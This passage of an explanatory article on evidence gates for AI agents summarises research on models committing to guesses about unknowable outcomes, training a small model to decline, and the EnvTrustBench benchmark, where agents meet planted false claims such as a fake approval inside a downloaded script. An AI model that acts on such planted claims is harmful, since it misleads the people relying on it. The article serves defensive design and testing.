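The full panel showed prices, trading volume and technical indicators, which are statistics traders compute from past prices. In the last row, where the panel was visibly about something else, the models nearly always held back, so they were not responding to just any table of numbers.

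The 54.0% figure overstates the models' confidence. Most of their answers gave a probability close to 50%, and with the full panel, only 7.5% of decisions were answers at least 15 points from 50%. A client who hears "52%" has not been badly misled. But for an agent that can trade, the choice to go ahead matters more than the stated probability. Commitment rose by 48 points as the evidence grew, while the average distance of the stated probability from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

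Committed answers with the full panel also did worse than answering 50% every time would have. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.281, compared with 0.250 for a constant 50%. The models mostly followed recent price trends and agreed with each other on the same case 90% of the time, so the score might have been different in another market period.

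### Invented figures

The panel might have contained a little real information, so Aggarwal kept its appearance and replaced its contents with figures for the same asset from other dates. In the most extreme version, every number was false but consistent with the others, so no model could detect the switch by arithmetic. Aggarwal tested the same 12 models on 24 new cases.

| Panel | Commitment |
|---|---|
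| Short panel | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real data | 37.6% |
| Full panel, six indicators replaced | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every figure replaced | 36.8% |

Aggarwal sometimes calls the first condition "no panel", but it included the price, its seven-day change, one indicator and the trading volume, so the rise of about 12 points is the effect of lengthening a panel. On average, it made little difference whether the figures were true. The real and wholly invented panels differed by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from 4.5 points lower for the invented panel to 2.7 points higher.

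Few of the models behaved like the average, and the result comes mainly from three Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 5 committed on 4.2% of short panels and 62.5% of full ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0% to 45.8%, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 0% to 12.5%. Two OpenAI models and Gemma committed at least 88% of the time with every panel. Four models never committed, although one of them, Qwen3.7-plus, gave unreadable replies three-quarters of the time. The remaining two, from Google and Meta, responded weakly.

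Even for those three, the results depended on the choice of questions. Aggarwal ran a second set about cryptocurrency prices, sports results and rain ten days ahead. With the fullest panel, Opus committed on 86.1% of these and Haiku on none, the reverse of their order in the fabrication test. Both OpenAI models committed every time. To know how its agent behaves, a company would have to test it on the kind of question the company uses it for.

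In another test, Aggarwal gave seven models cryptocurrency questions and varied the number of indicators shown. The models committed 0% of the time with no indicators, 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven. This matters for gates because each extra lookup adds to the display.

### Why another lookup doesn't help

The models could read the panels. Aggarwal asked a second kind of question about the same data, such as whether a particular indicator was above 42.6. The models declined none of these 864 questions and made one error in 859 answers. Their mistake on the other questions was to treat data that answered a different question as if it answered the client's.

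Uncertainty about next month's price is aleatoric, so a gate that forces a search cannot remove it. Suppose a company lets its agent refund a valid charge as a goodwill gesture, but only if the customer would otherwise cancel next month. The agent is unsure whether the customer would cancel, so the gate makes it look up the account age, then recent logins, then a satisfaction score. None of these establishes what the customer will do. If the agent resembles the models that responded to longer panels, it may become more willing to issue the refund with each lookup.

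An evidence-required gate can fail in the same way if its list requires "account age, logins and satisfaction score". The agent finds all three and the gate opens. The list should name the fact the policy depends on, and when nobody can know that fact yet, the gate should end the search and send the decision elsewhere.

This doesn't mean the agent has to refuse. Businesses make decisions about unpredictable events all the time, and if past data show that low satisfaction scores predict cancellations, the company can weigh the probability against the costs, as Howard's method does. But the agent shouldn't treat a prediction as an established fact, or invent one from figures that nobody has shown to be predictive.

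Adding a paragraph of instructions that told the models to classify the question before acting reduced overall commitment with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, with no measurable harm on answerable questions. With these instructions and the full panel, the models called the question irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time, and after doing so they committed in only 0.9% of cases (0.4% when combined with results from the bare question). A paragraph of similar length telling the models to be thorough and diligent reduced overall commitment only to 47.6%, so the improvement did not come merely from adding instructions.

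These figures imply that almost all the remaining commitments came from the 10% of cases that the models misclassified. If 0.9% of the other 90% led to a commitment, those cases account for only 0.8 of the 10.2 percentage points. So the step from classification to action worked well, and builders would gain more from improving the classification. A harness could enforce the step by requiring a classification first and disabling the action whenever the answer is "nobody can know this yet".

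### Training a small model to decline

Aggarwal also tried to train the behaviour into Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The training set had 540 synthetic cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the cases with unknowable answers included an impressive but useless panel. Aggarwal paired these with cases whose panel settled the question, so the model could not succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

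The trained model never committed on the original 40 market cases, at any level of evidence, though with so few cases the true rate could still be as high as 8.8%. But when given only two prices, it responded with a web search request in 27 of the 40 cases, although no search could have helped. A second stage of training reduced that to one case.

For the other three subjects, Aggarwal calculated the score as the percentage of unknowable questions the model declined minus the percentage of answerable questions it declined. A perfect model scores 100, and a model that always or never declines scores 0. Six separately trained versions scored 62 to 100 on cryptocurrency, 83 to 100 on sports and 75 to 100 on weather. The training set contained 24 sports questions, but removing them did not change the range of sports scores. It did make the cryptocurrency scores less stable, with a new low of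 46.

The model could have earned these scores just by spotting the word "will". Every unknowable question in the three subjects contained it and no answerable one did, so a model that declined whenever it saw the word would have scored 100. Aggarwal therefore wrote new questions that broke the pattern. One asked whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour, which is about the future but answerable. Another asked about a die that someone had already rolled and covered. The trained model declined none of the 48 answerable questions about the future and all 54 unknowable ones about the present. Words such as "fair" and "covered" may still have given some answers away.

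The training failed when the response format left no room to reason. One prompt asked for only a decision and a probability, and the first trained version wrote no reasoning in any of its 288 responses. Its scores fell to 54 on cryptocurrency, 4 on sports and −8 on weather. Its usual error was to search pointlessly instead of declining, not to act without evidence. However, one version trained on the smaller set of 516 cases committed to a probability on all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions. Across all versions, accuracy on answerable questions also dropped, from at least 88.9% to at most 77.8%. Aggarwal could not fully separate the effect of the format from differences between the sets of questions. Still, a builder whose harness accepts only a bare tool call should test whether letting the model reason first changes its actions.

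All of these results come from one independent researcher, who has released the model outputs so that others can recompute the figures. The weather results are the weakest. The panel included a forecast probability of rain, which has some skill even ten days ahead, so a model that repeated it may have been right to answer. The trained model was also very small by current standards, and the experiments don't show whether the same training would work on a large one.

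### False and outdated claims

Most questions at a refund desk do have an answer, but a record may give the wrong one. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) introduces EnvTrustBench, a benchmark of such cases. In each case, an agent doing ordinary work comes across a plausible but false claim. The agent can check the claim against current records, but its instructions do not tell it to. A run fails if the agent acts on the claim and gets the wrong result.

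In one scenario, similar to the refund example, an agent has to choose a ledger for checking a company's bills. The request, the list of ledgers and the policy all point to the current ledger, but a guidance note claims that the job must use an archived one. Agents chose the archived ledger in 93.4% of runs, the worst result of the 11 scenarios.

Sheng and colleagues ran 55 cases five times each on each of 14 model-harness pairs. Agents followed the false claim in 3,206 of the 3,850 runs, or 83.3%. The rate ranged from 55.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code to 96.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw.

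These rates are evidence that agents often leave an available check unused, but they don't estimate how often deployed agents fail. Every case contains a trap, and the benchmark's designers used results from earlier runs to write later cases. The designers also expected agents to do the tasks correctly without the false claim. If agents couldn't, some failures might reflect a confusing task instead.

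Here too, the averages hide large differences between scenarios. Sonnet chose the wrong ledger in all 25 runs of the billing scenario but made no errors in the 25 runs of another, where an agent had to decide whether a database change could proceed. In one of those cases, a downloaded script included a claim that the change had approval, and running it would have overwritten the agent's decision. The agent read the script without running it, saw what it would do, and looked for approval in the current records. It found none and allowed only a trial run.

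Sheng and colleagues conclude that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness. That holds for their averages, but in a scenario about choosing login software, Qwen3.6-Plus followed the false claim in 8% of runs in Codex and 100% of runs in OpenClaw. Builders should therefore test the model and harness they intend to use together.

The false claims can come from stored files, live tool output, outdated information, the agent's own memory and programs it might run, according to the EnvTrustBench website, *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale*. Sheng and colleagues also inspected the code of four open-source harnesses. All four could block a command until someone approved it, but none could force the agent to verify a claim before relying on it, and none kept general records of how fresh the agent's evidence was. A person who approves a command may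 therefore see the action but not the false claim behind it.

A bad source can leave an agent worse off than no source. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions that required several linked facts, and varied only the text that the search tool returned. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B, where 100 means the answer matches the correct one word for word.

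| What the search tool returned | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct text | 44.8 |
| One misleading result, then correct text | 39.1 |
| Nothing useful | 22.3 |
| Related pages without the right evidence | 9.5 |
| Text from the wrong pages | 4.7 |

GPT-4o, a stronger model, followed the same pattern, with 65.8 for correct text, 52.7 for no text and 2.8 for the wrong pages. Both models are old, so current models may not show drops of the same size. For gate design, the second row suggests that one bad result does limited damage if the agent then reaches a good source. Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable helped only a little. Qwen's runs with more hedging after the first search were more likely to fail, so hedged language didn't show that the agent was being careful.

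### Rejecting misleading documents

One response is to filter documents before the agent reads them. Das and Roy (2026) describe a system in which MARTA does this in *Look Before You Leap* (not Althoubi's paper of the same name). Before the model writes anything, MARTA measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It then compares that state with a short description of each available document and either retrieves one or lets the model answer from memory. Das and Roy trained MARTA on pairs of similar documents, only one of which helps. If a question is about version 1.0 of a programming library, for example, the manual for version 0.2 uses most of the same words but may give the wrong answer.

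MARTA rejected 87.6% of such misleading documents and accepted 99.8% of the correct ones. A filter based on similarity of meaning rejected 21.8% of the misleading documents. MARTA's check took about 12 milliseconds, compared with 450 for a retrieval. When Das and Roy disabled the uncertainty signal, performance fell from 91.5% to 54.2%, which suggests that performance depended heavily on the signal.

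On questions that needed several linked facts, MARTA retrieved the necessary text only 68.4% of the time, compared with 88.1% for a system that always retrieves. Like any other uncertainty trigger, it misses errors the model makes confidently. Das and Roy tested it on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report that it beat a version that ignores the documents by more than 17 points on the linked-fact questions, but their rates for the two, 68.4% and 61.2%, differ by about 7 points.

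For a refund, the more serious problem is that MARTA lets the model answer from memory after rejecting evidence. This is sensible for a question about history, but C2's status isn't in the model's memory. A gate that rejects a record should treat the fact as still missing. MARTA might not even reject C1's record, because "$49.99" would make the model less uncertain about C2's amount.

### Five checks on the evidence

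For each required fact, a gate should therefore check the evidence's source, date and target, whether it is independent of the other evidence, and whether it bears on the decision.

The evidence must come from an authoritative source for the fact, such as the payment ledger rather than a note in a shared folder. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing confirms that the evidence came from that source. The harness should therefore record which tool returned the text and ignore any label in the text itself, such as "official billing policy".

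A date check has to cover more than when the agent read the record. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that a note can link correctly to its original source after a newer record has replaced that source. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) examines another gap, in which new information appears between the decision and the action. *EA-Graph* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that refuses a query if any fact behind the answer is stale. If the system only gave a warning, the agent could still use the answer.

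Checking the target can be as simple as comparing the charge number in the record with the one in the refund call. For agents that work from screenshots, *TWS-V* (2026) recommends logging the source, context, target and time of the evidence for every action. Logging took about 0.16 milliseconds per check, so it adds little delay.

Independence matters whenever a gate accepts agreement between sources as proof. Suppose C2 is equally likely to be a duplicate or not, and two sources that are each right 90% of the time both say that it is. If their errors are independent, the probability of a duplicate is

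0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 98.8%.

If the second source copied the first, the probability stays at 90%, and a gate that requires 95% should stay closed. It should open if the sources are independent. Three agents that share a model or a search tool may likewise add much less evidence than three independent agents would. Telling the model to count copies once is only a partial solution. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) observes that this instruction can also make the model give less weight to evidence that isn't a copy. It is safer for the harness to trace each report back to the record it came from.

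It is hardest to check whether the evidence bears on the decision. Aggarwal's real market panels came from a proper source, had the right date and described the right asset, yet they did not show where the price would go. *Sufficient Context* (2024) had already found that extra context can make models less likely to abstain when they should. An obvious mismatch is easier to handle. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model instructed to answer only from the supplied text abstained in all 147 runs with off-topic passages. But when the text is relevant and false, the same instruction leaves the model no other source to rely on. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages where a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one, and instructions to abstain did not reliably keep them from being misled.

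One practical test is to have the agent state, before the lookup, which result would lead it to refund C2 and which would lead it to decline. If no possible result would change the action, the lookup has no value by Howard's measure, and the gate shouldn't count it as support.

Code can compare sources, dates and charge numbers, and it can trace copies if the harness keeps the necessary records. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as evidence for each fact, because a model that judges this during the task may be swayed by the same misleading evidence.

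When evidence fails a check, the agent also has to drop any conclusions it drew from that evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined failed runs and found 34 cases where something prompted a response, usually a new plan or another attempt. None of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next step but kept the false belief. The gate should therefore check the refund again after any correction, using only the remaining evidence.
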